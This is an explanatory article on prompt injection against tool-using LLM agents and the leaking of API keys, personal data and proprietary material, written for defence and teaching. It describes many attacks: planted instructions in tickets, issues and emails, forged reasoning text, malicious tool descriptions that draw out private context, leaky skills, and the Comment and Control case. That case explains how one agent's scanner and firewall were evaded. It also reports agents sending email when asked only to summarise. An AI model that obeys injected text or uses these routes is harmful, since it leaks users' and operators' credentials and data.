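# Why LLM agents need defending: API keys, user data and intellectual property in systems that use tools

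## What is a tool-using agent, and how can an outsider take control of it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small unit (a token) at a time. By itself, it cannot open a file, look up an order or send an email. An LLM agent is a model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Companies use agents to write code, handle email and deal with customers. For that work, an agent needs passwords to other systems, access to people's records and often a large share of the company's own documents. The main security problem with agents is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Anyone who can get text into the model's input can try to use whatever the agent has access to.

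### One request, step by step

A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It builds the model's input, runs the model's tool calls and holds the permissions and approval rules. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) of OpenAI describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. An agent that answers support tickets for an online shop can work the same way.

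Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. It includes the shop's standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, any earlier conversation, and her ticket. In OpenAI's interface, each item of the initial input has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) showing how much weight the model should give it. All of this text then becomes one sequence of tokens.

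The model's output is either a finished reply or a request for a tool call. Here it would probably be a request to look up the customer's payments. The model only writes out the name of a tool and some arguments, and the harness runs the query on the payments database, using access the shop has granted. The harness then appends the result to the context and runs the model again. Now that the context shows two charges, the model may request a refund, then an email to the customer, and so on until it writes a reply that contains no tool call.

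Bolin points out that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and that each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. A paragraph that enters the context at the second step is therefore still there at the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the history, as Codex does when the conversation grows too long.

The shop does not have to write all the tools itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. A courier might run one so that the support agent can track parcels. A skill is a packaged set of written instructions and scripts that gives an agent a procedure, such as the shop's routine for disputed charges. MCP servers and skills both increase the number of people whose text enters the agent's context. The courier's tool descriptions, for example,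 are added before the customer writes anything. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach) covers only the product's own command-line tool. Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose the ticket also contains instructions for the model to look up other customers' orders and include them in the reply. If the model follows them and the harness has no rule against it, the harness will run the lookup and send the email, just as it did for the honest customer. The attacker doesn't need to guess a password or run code on the shop's machines.

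An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content that the agent reads while working. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note that others draw this line by whether the attacker is the end user or the supplier of third-party data, but do not use the distinction themselves, presumably because the same text can fall on either side. The malicious ticket is a direct injection if customers chat with the support agent themselves, and an indirect one if the agent works for the shop's staff and reads the queue for them. The distinction is still worth keeping because the victims differ. In a direct injection the user attacks the operator or its other customers, whereas an indirect one lets a stranger attack a user who may never see the text.

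Most early discussion of attacks on language models assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) are credited with the first demonstration of indirect injection, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They compromised Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications by planting text where the model would later retrieve it. The text could be on a web page, even if human visitors couldn't see it. They also described delivering it by email, inside images, and through text that a user copies and pastes without checking. They concluded that processing retrieved text could amount to running someone else's code.

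Current models still have the weakness found in those older systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review from September 2026, reports that they cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. It describes the problem as worse in agents, because their everyday tasks require them to read emails, websites and database entries that other people wrote.

### Why the model has no dependable boundary

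Developers try to mark the boundary between instructions and data by wrapping outside content in tags or adding a sentence that tells the model to treat it only as data. But *AgentSecBench* (2026) observes that this distinction is often just more prose in the prompt, all of which the model receives as text. Such text may influence the output, but it does not enforce the boundary.

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found a way to measure the problem without any attacker. They gave a model a task, such as judging whether a passage was positive or negative, and slipped in an unrelated question: what is a group of crows called? The word "murder" hardly ever turns up in a verdict on sentiment, so its presence shows that the model answered the question instead of processing it. They placed the question once among the instructions and once in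 the data. The score is

separation = (cases answered in the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (all cases answered in the instructions).

A model that ignored every instruction in its data would score 1, and one that did not distinguish instructions from data would score about 0. None of the models tested achieved high separation across 9,160 examples. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are of little use now, but the definition remains more useful.

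In a more recent study, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was constant, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation in which every line, including the model's own reasoning, was tagged as user text. The classifiers gave the reasoning-style text an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so its style had outweighed its tag.

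This matters for security because the provider controls the tags, but anyone can imitate a style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but another experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. They forged text in the style of a model's reasoning, then reworded it to keep the argument but remove the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The main attack tests used only OpenAI models, and OpenAI has since released newer ones, so the exact figures will not carry over.

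### The comparison with SQL injection

This confusion also occurred in earlier software. An online shop's search page, for example, builds a command in SQL, the language of many databases, from a fixed part and whatever the visitor types. If the program just joins the two strings, a visitor can type characters that end the data and begin a new command, which the database will execute. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program first fixes the structure of the query, with a blank for the value, and then adds the visitor's input, which can no longer change that structure.

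*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, for the company LaunchSafe) groups SQL injection with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, and sums up their history as "detection lost and structure won". A parser solved SQL injection, rather than better recognition of malicious queries, because SQL has a grammar that determines which parts of a query are commands.

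English has no grammar that separates instructions from data. "Please confirm that you have received this" is an instruction to the person who gets the email but data to the assistant summarising it, and nothing in the sentence marks the difference. Developers make the problem worse by training models to follow instructions wherever they occur. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that models don't separate the two either, because inside a model there is only ever the "next token". He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers an LLM "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting what it can do when confused.

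*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that these attacks cannot be prevented perfectly. It argues that a model which represents instructions and data in the same way cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, that untrusted text still enters the computation that determines the model's behaviour, and that finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways of wording the same request. Even if the proof is sound, it leaves open how low the failure rate can go, and it applies only to architectures that do not enforce a separation between instructions and data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an attempt to build in such a separation by rotating the numerical representation of data tokens, so that the same word has a different internal form as data than as an instruction. Models with this change separated the two better,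 even without special safety training, though the separation is not guaranteed.

A more awkward objection is that the line between instructions and data may be in the wrong place. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent has to judge whether the approval is real. If it disregards every such statement, it will miss the true ones, but if it accepts them, anyone willing to lie can deceive it. Skills and stored memories also contain instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call their argument informal, but it applies more widely than the proof, since it would hold even for a model that could tell instructions from data perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that hostile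 data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call, for instance by supplying a false address, even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

### Who attacks, and for what

Three kinds of attacker matter for agents, and they differ in what they control.

| Attacker | What they control | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who plants text | Content that the agent will read while working | The author of a web page or attachment that the agent opens |
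| A malicious user | The messages typed to the agent, often with many tries | A customer who asks for other people's orders |
| The author of a malicious tool or skill | Its description or instructions, its code, and the results it returns | Whoever runs the parcel-tracking server |

These three attackers correspond roughly to the outsider, the semi-trusted user and the supply-chain attacker in Chu (2026), *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu also observes that most agents implicitly give high trust to tool results and other outside content, which they should trust least. The tool's author has a further advantage over the other two, because any argument the model passes to the tool goes straight to the author, who may not need an injection to collect it.

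Narisetty and colleagues prudently assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep revising the attack. A defence that works only while it is secret would fail against such an attacker. They also assume that the attacker cannot alter the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or the software that enforces the rules.

The assets at stake are credentials, personal data and proprietary material. A credential is a secret that proves identity or grants access, such as a password or an API key. An API key is a string that a program presents in order to use a service. Personal data means customers' and employees' records, messages and files. Proprietary material includes source code, internal documents and the instructions the operator wrote for the agent. The shop can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft, but it cannot make a leaked customer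 address private again. Exfiltration means transferring any of these assets to someone not entitled to them, and it requires both access to the data and a route out of the system. An injected agent can also do harm without leaking anything, for instance by refunding the wrong person.

An agent can also leak information without an attacker, by sending a reply that the user never asked for and that contains something the recipient should not have. Zverev and colleagues show an email assistant, built on the small model Phi-3-medium, that was told to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. When a colleague's friendly note about a team event asked for a confirmation, the assistant called the function for sending email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama-3.3-70B on emails that merely mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so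 the model should never have replied, but it did in 49.8% of cases. Their experiments also included newer systems, up to GPT-5.4, and they report that models given permission to act on one request in a message also acted on another that the permission did not cover in up to 65% of cases.

### How researchers count attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate depends on what counts as the goal. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues gave an agent command-line access and a local file of secrets, asked it to summarise a web page containing an injection, and counted a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. The rate might well have been higher if they had counted every run in which the agent opened the file. Ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on all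 models but one, which had a rate of 26%. With forged reasoning added, the rates were 56–70%. A success rate therefore describes a model under a particular attack, and a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

The number of attempts matters as much. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded. In coding tasks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets must have been much harder than others. A reader who sees only one of these success rates will misjudge the risk.

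Researchers also distinguish static attacks, a fixed set written in advance, from adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises with knowledge of the defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recorded a success rate under 1% for static attacks on one email assistant. The rate rose to 96.7% when a repeated process revised the apparent circumstances of the request, such as who was asking and on what authority.

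## Why does every tool count as attack surface?

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can put something in or get something out. A chatbot without tools has a small one, and if text that a user pastes in deceives it, the user gets a wrong answer. The same text could lead a shop's support agent to issue a refund or send an email, because the harness carries out the model's requests with the shop's own access.

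The argument for counting every tool as attack surface assumes that some injections will succeed. A successful injection can reach only what the agent's tools can reach, so each new tool can increase the possible damage. Many tools also bring in text that strangers wrote, which can contain more injections.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that an injection may do little to an agent in a tight sandbox with few permissions, but the same injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. The brief reports no measurements for this, but the point largely holds without them, because an agent can only leak files it has access to.

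### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, collected usage statistics. The engineers gave the compiler permission to save them in its own directory, which also held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, not whether the customer was allowed to, so the compiler overwrote the records.

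Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. He also pointed out that the code for writing the output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the engineers later gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that could once read only the shop's manual may become dangerous when someone connects the payments system, even if its instructions haven't changed.

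Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open when an approved person walks up. If the shop's database works this way, it checks only that a lookup comes from the support agent, so the lookup succeeds even if the order belongs to someone other than the customer who asked. Hardy, like Miller and colleagues, prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The customer would supply a capability for her own orders, and the agent could not open anyone else's.

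Recent advice to companies that use agents makes the same distinction. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security vendor Semgrep, retells Hardy's story and predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates".

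An agent is in one respect a worse deputy than the compiler, because it can take names, addresses and reasons from any text it reads, whereas the compiler took a file name from a single field. Capabilities wouldn't remove the whole problem, because permissions can be dangerous in combination even when each is used exactly as the user granted it. For example, an email assistant properly has its user's authority to read the inbox and to send mail, and a stranger's message can lead it to do both in sequence.

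### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its best-known name. Willison, who also coined the term prompt injection, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A theft needs all three because the attacker must get text in, reach something worth taking and send it out. An agent that has them lets an attacker attempt the whole theft through text alone.

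Willison listed 17 products and services where the problem appeared between April 2023 and June 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. The list is evidence that companies often shipped the combination, but it doesn't show how often criminals exploited it. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He noted that this fix isn't available when users assemble their own set of tools through MCP, because no vendor controls the combination.

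Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. In its example, an email assistant receives spam with instructions to collect the inbox's contents and forward them. The designer can stop the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, running it in a test environment with no real data, or letting it send new messages only to trusted recipients or after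 a person has read the draft.

The trifecta and the Rule of Two differ most clearly when an attack does harm without stealing data. Suppose the support agent refunds an order that never existed because of a ticket it read. The trifecta doesn't cover this loss because no information was stolen, but the Rule of Two does because the agent read an untrustworthy ticket, had access to a sensitive payments system and changed that system's state. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that his trifecta covered only data theft and welcomed the addition of state changes.

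Meta's rule permits an agent to have any two properties, and the original diagram labelled every pair "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta has since changed that label. It was too generous, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change state may do harm without seeing any private data. Meta's wording addresses this risk by including sensitive systems in property B, so an agent without B should be able to alter only things that don't matter, such as files in a test environment. This works only if the designer knows in advance every system that matters.

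The rule applies only "within a session", which is also a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent's memory can preserve injected text and bring it back long after the original source is gone. An agent might browse the web on Monday with no access to private data, save a note containing injected text, and open the inbox on Tuesday. Each session appears to follow the rule, but the injection still gets through unless the designer treats the saved note as untrusted input.

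### Entrances, stores and exits

A single tool can give an attacker everything needed to steal data. Willison's example is the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Anyone can file an issue (a problem report) on a public project, so an attacker can use one to give the agent malicious instructions. If the agent follows them, it can copy data from private projects into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on a public project, where outsiders can read it. Email carries the same risk because strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private messages, and the account can send new ones.

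*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), which began as internal guidance for engineers at the company Liberis, makes the same argument against agents that control a browser where the user is logged in to other sites. The agent can reach anything in those accounts, any page it reads may contain instructions, and any request it sends can leak data.

Exits are the hardest of the three to list completely. A tool called "send email" is an obvious exit, but data can also leave through operations that look like reading or ordinary work.

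| Exit | How the data leaves | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fetched web address | The agent puts the data into the address, and the site's owner finds it in the server's log | Opening a page looks like reading |
| A loaded image | The image's address contains the data, and the browser or chat window requests it | The program that displays the reply may load the image without asking |
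| A link in a reply | The user clicks on an address that contains the data | The agent itself contacts nobody |
| A public comment, issue or shared document | The agent writes the data where the attacker can read it | Staff may think of the page as internal |
| Arguments to a third-party tool | The tool's operator receives whatever the model passes to it | The call looks like normal use |
| An ordinary reply | The attacker is the customer who asked | Replying is the agent's job |

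Willison describes how data can leave through web addresses, images and links. *Agentic AI and Security* adds public pages and MCP servers that other companies host, and describes a demonstration in which data left through a comment. A company had connected its public help desk to Jira, a tool for tracking work, so that customers' messages became Jira tickets automatically. An employee asked an agent only to look through some tickets, but the attacker's ticket led it to search for login tokens and post them as a comment on that same ticket, where the public could read them.

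### How a description can draw data out

The name and description of a third-party tool can be enough to extract data, even if the tool's author plants no text anywhere else. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Duke and Stanford universities, measured how much data that text alone could obtain. The paper identifies three conditions for theft through a malicious tool: the agent must select the tool, the model must pass private context in the arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. Earlier attacks focused on selection and code. *ContextLeak* focuses on the arguments, because a tool normally receives only the parts of a conversation that the model passes to it.

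In their scenario, the attacker publishes a tool in an online directory and a user installs it. The attacker knows which agent product the user has and can run a copy of it, but does not know the user's requests, conversation history, other tools or underlying model. The researchers trained a language model to write tool names and descriptions, using 800 simulated users from fields such as email, finance and medicine. A candidate scored zero if the agent did not call the tool, and otherwise scored higher the more closely the arguments the agent passed to the tool reproduced the user's private context. The resulting descriptions read like ordinary documentation and imply that the tool needs the information to work properly, without openly telling the agent to disclose anything.

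The researchers then tried the tools on 200 new simulated users. With Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, the agent selected the malicious tool for 92% of users when the target was the user's request, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of installed tools. For requests and histories, they scored the copy that reached the tool as

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn the arguments into the original) ÷ (length of the longer text),

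so a perfect copy scores 1. When the agent selected the tool, the average was 0.99 for requests and 0.85 for histories. For tool lists, the arguments contained 65% of the names on average.

The attack also worked on six models that the researchers had not trained it against, including GPT-5.1, with selection rates of 56–85%. They ran a more realistic test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Choosing among 20 tools, it selected the malicious one in 22 of 100 cases, and the copies then scored 0.77. Jia and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions better. Claude's selection rate doesn't fit that suggestion well, since it was lower than that of any of the seven models in the main tests. But it doesn't refute the suggestion, because Claude had more tools to choose from and the researchers had trained this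 version of the attack on a different model.

Four detectors, one of them built for MCP tools, missed 97–100% of 200 malicious tool descriptions, while wrongly flagging at most 2% of honest ones. Malicious descriptions are hard to tell apart from honest ones because honest tools also ask for information. A flight-search tool, for example, needs a destination and may well give better results with the user's whole request. Two models trained to resist injection selected the malicious tool in only 6–10% of cases. However, the small model they were both built from selected the correct honest tool only 18% of the time before that training, so the result is weak evidence of how the same training would affect a stronger model.

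The experiment begins after the user has installed the malicious tool, so it doesn't measure how often people install such tools. The conversations were synthetic. In most cases the agent called the malicious tool before any legitimate tool had returned a result, so the rates don't cover the customer records that a longer task might load. Even so, the study shows a way to leak data that file restrictions wouldn't block, because the model supplied the data in the call and the malicious tool never had to open a file.

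### Counting the routes

An invented example shows how quickly these combinations grow. Suppose the support agent reads four kinds of text that outsiders can influence: tickets, attachments, product reviews and the courier's tracking results. It can open five private stores: customer records, payment records, supplier contracts, internal manuals and source code. It has three exits: email, web requests and the arguments it passes to the courier's tool. An attacker needs one of each, so

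routes = entrances × stores × exits = 4 × 5 × 3 = 60.

Closing one exit leaves 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 routes, and closing all three leaves none. Removing one store instead leaves 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. If the shop connects its social media account, public comments become a fifth entrance, private messages a sixth store and new posts a fourth exit. This one tool doubles the number of routes from 60 to 5 × 6 × 4 = 120.

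Some of the sixty routes are much easier to use than others, however, so the danger isn't proportional to their number. A designer who only tried to minimise the count could close the wrong exits. Suppose attempts through email succeed 10% of the time and attempts through either of the other two exits succeed 1% of the time. Closing email would remove only 20 routes but cut the attacker's best chance from 10% to 1%, while closing the other two exits would remove 40 routes and leave that chance at 10%.

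Unlike other counts, a count of zero routes stays the same however the routes are weighted, but it is only as reliable as the list of exits. If the shop has forgotten that its ticket viewer loads images, closing the three exits on its list still leaves 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 routes.

### How far the argument holds

Not quite every tool is attack surface, but it makes sense to treat each one that way until someone has checked what it can read, change and send, and who wrote it. A calculator written by the shop's own engineers adds no route for an attacker if it runs locally, stores nothing and makes no network requests. The same calculator from an unknown author might add one, because its description enters the agent's context and its author may receive the arguments.

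A more serious objection is that removing one part of the trifecta stops the theft but leaves other harms possible. An agent that has private data and a way to send it out can still send a file to the wrong person by mistake, even if it reads nothing from strangers. If it has private data and reads strangers' text but can't send anything out, a false claim in a ticket can still mislead the employee who reads its summary. Meta counts misinformation in a response among the lower-consequence outcomes that its rule does not cover, which seems optimistic if the summary tells someone which bank account to pay.

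Many useful agents, however, need all three capabilities. An email assistant, for example, needs to read strangers' messages, see the inbox and send replies. According to *Agentic AI and Security*, it is almost impossible to keep all sensitive data away from coding tools, because they run on developers' machines and have at least some access to source code. Meta also admits that some sought-after uses will not fit its rule easily, such as background processes in which asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

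Designers therefore tend to narrow a capability instead of removing it. The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and holds the user's private details, but it asks for confirmation before it books or pays, and it opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. Confirmation requires an attentive user, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, which would give only the illusion of oversight. A list of approved recipients avoids this problem, and Meta counts an email assistant with such a list as having only two of the three properties. The assistant can still send private data to everyone on the list, including anyone whose account an attacker has taken over.

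## How do API keys and other credentials get out?

A thief who copies an API key gets whatever the service behind it will provide, whereas a copied document gives them only the information in it. The key may give access to records that don't exist yet, and the power to change or delete records. Many keys are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If a malicious ticket leads the shop's support agent to reveal its payments key, the thief can go on issuing refunds from another computer until someone revokes the key, even if the shop deletes the ticket and switches off the agent.

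Revocation only helps if somebody notices the theft and acts on it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, reports that 64% of the credentials confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked. A credential's value to a thief also depends on its permissions and expiry date. A key that expires in an hour and can read only parcel numbers is worth little, and less than many documents.

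### Five stages of a leak

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide a credential leak into five stages. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a vault for keeping keys away from the model, but the scheme is useful without the product.

1. **Introduction.** Someone puts a reusable credential where the agent will come across it, such as a chat message, a prompt template, a source file or the configuration of an MCP server.
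2. **Propagation.** Software copies the credential into the context, the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages.
3. **Trigger.** An injection, a malicious tool's response or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse the credential.
4. **Execution.** The credential authorises whatever its permissions allow, including reading, deleting, publishing or running up a bill.
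5. **Persistence.** Whoever has copied a long-lived credential can keep using it outside the original agent, user account and session.

Developers often publish credentials in the files they use to configure or instruct agents. GitGuardian, a security vendor, found more than 24,000 credentials in public MCP configurations in the protocol's first full year, according to SC Media. *The New .env*, from another security vendor, Radware, found database passwords and keys for payment and AI services in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and publish with their code. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential this way, the credential appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so the developers had apparently written it down for the agent.

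Pasting a key into a chat is hard to undo because the key gets copied. An employee can delete the message a minute later, but by then the harness may have saved the conversation, a logging service may have recorded the request, and the model may have written the key into a script. Most of these systems keep text by design, and nobody can easily list all the copies.

Leaks don't always follow the five stages in order. Some need no trigger because the ordinary copying in the second stage already delivers the key to an outsider. In others, the key starts in the agent's runtime environment and enters the context only after an injection prompts the agent to look for it.

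Kenney and colleagues argue that a design can eliminate the first two stages by keeping reusable credentials out of anything the model or its code can see, which is the purpose of a vault. They concede that this does not address execution, because an agent that never sees a key can still make harmful requests with it. GitGuardian makes the same point about an attack called GitLost, in which an injection exploited an agent's existing access to code repositories without anyone stealing the credential.

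### Skills that leak their users' keys

Skills are a good place to look for the early stages, because their scripts often run on the user's own computer and can usually read the same configuration files and environment variables as the agent. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to a program, and developers often store keys in them. Code from a public marketplace therefore gets the ambient authority that Miller and colleagues describe.

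Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, SkillsMP. They defined a leak as any exposure of a credential to a recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed. They searched the skills' text and code to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox containing fake keys, three times on an ordinary request and three times with an injection planted in the content that the skill processed. Three of the researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and cleared 907 that had openly declared they would send the credential and needed to do so.

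That left 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The cause was negligence in 437 of the skills and malice in 83. At the same rate, the whole marketplace would contain about 5,200 affected skills. The study counts a skill that nobody installed the same as a popular one, so it doesn't show how many users lost a key.

The negligent skills had 1,371 issues between them, and some skills had more than one kind.

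| What the developer did | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printed a credential in debugging output or another message | 1,007 | 352 |
| Wrote a credential into the published files | 249 | 107 |
| Passed a credential in an exposed place, such as a command's arguments | 110 | 77 |
| Left a credential in a temporary file, command history or similar | 5 | 5 |

Debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the issues due to negligence and 59% of all 1,708 issues. Programmers often print values to check that their code works. On a developer's own machine, only she sees this output, but when an agent runs the script, it enters the model's context. The agent then sends any printed key to the model's provider with every later request in the session, and an attacker can try to extract it through prompt injection. One skill for Google Workspace printed two OAuth tokens, which let a program act for a user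 without the user's password. The researchers confirmed in a sandbox that an attacker could then use planted text to extract the tokens.

Commit messages (notes that programmers save with each change) mentioned AI assistants in 72% of the cases where developers had written credentials into the files. Chen and colleagues suggest that these assistants spread insecure habits. They may be right, but the 72% figure doesn't support this if assistants are just as common among developers of unaffected skills, so a comparison with those skills would help.

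The 83 malicious skills are fewer, about one in 205 of the sample, but an attacker doesn't have to find and exploit a mistake in them. One advertised weather forecasts while its code read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. Another claimed to help with cryptocurrency trading but downloaded a program that imitated a Mac password prompt and watched the clipboard for keys. About 37% of the malicious skills combined several techniques, typically disguising a command to evade scanners and then using it to take control of the machine.

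A scanner that reads only code will miss many of these leaks. In 76.3% of the affected skills, the leak depended on both the written instructions and the code. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function, and the function might forward it to an address that isn't in the instructions.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6%, were exploitable when run. They describe this as leakage during normal execution, which is too strong. By their own breakdown, 283 skills, more than half of those affected, leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one ordinary run and counted as vulnerable because they also leaked after processing planted text.

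After the researchers reported their results, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which they had published a credential. But other people had already copied many of these projects, and fixing the original doesn't change the copies. The published credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies, and one malicious program appeared in 330 files across 70 projects, under 15 different skill names. Deleting a key from a file also doesn't revoke it, so if the developer left the key active, anyone with a copy could still use it.

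### Comment and Control

Negligent skills can put a key in an agent's context, but an attacker can also make an agent fetch one. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan described such an attack on three agents that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. His account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Many projects use agents like these to review proposed changes or sort incoming problem reports. The agent has to read what outsiders write, and the job gives it credentials, including a key to pay for the model and often a token for the project itself.

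Guan, who worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on two of the three cases, put instructions in text that the agents would read as part of their job. The agents inspected the environment they were running in, found the credentials and published them on GitHub. The attacker didn't need a server, because both the injected instructions and the stolen keys passed through GitHub.

| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty |
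|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title of an issue and comments on it | A public comment on the issue | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | Text in an issue that the normal page view hides | A file in a new pull request | $500 |

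In the first two cases, opening the pull request or commenting on the issue was enough to start the agent. With Copilot, someone had to assign the issue to the agent, but that person saw only a harmless request.

Copilot was also the best defended. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the commands that the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for anything that looked like a key, and restricted the network addresses it could reach. Guan got past all three defences. The programs that launched those commands still held the credentials, the scanner did not detect them once they were encoded, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub because Copilot has to send code there.

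The vendors' replies suggest that they didn't regard this as an ordinary bug. Anthropic rated the severity 9.4 out of 10 but said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked the command Guan used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan points out that another command gives the same result, and recommends listing permitted tools instead of forbidden ones. GitHub closed his report as a known issue without significant risk, then reopened it after he showed from the product's code that its designers had tried to prevent this kind of leak.

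None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, a public identifier for a software flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Guan told The Register, in an article reproduced by ThreatCluster, that some users had set their installation to stay on a vulnerable version and might never learn of the vulnerability. Anthropic's block and its new documentation were public, but a project with no reason to check would have missed them.

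These were researchers' demonstrations, and the attack works only if the job has access to the project's secrets. By default, GitHub withholds those secrets from jobs triggered by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. But some maintainers override that default, and jobs triggered by issues and comments can leak them too.

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), including Guan, tried to find out how many projects are open to such attacks. They collected 112,568 workflows, the files that define these automated jobs, from active GitHub projects, and built a program to look for any that an outsider could hijack. The program ran the workflows in private test copies with fake credentials, traced how an outsider's text reached the agent, and revised its injection after each failure. It found 4,174 hijackable workflows, or 3.7%, and in most of them the worst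 outcome was a leaked credential. The share among workflows that use an agent is at least that high, and probably much higher, because those without one can't be hijacked this way.

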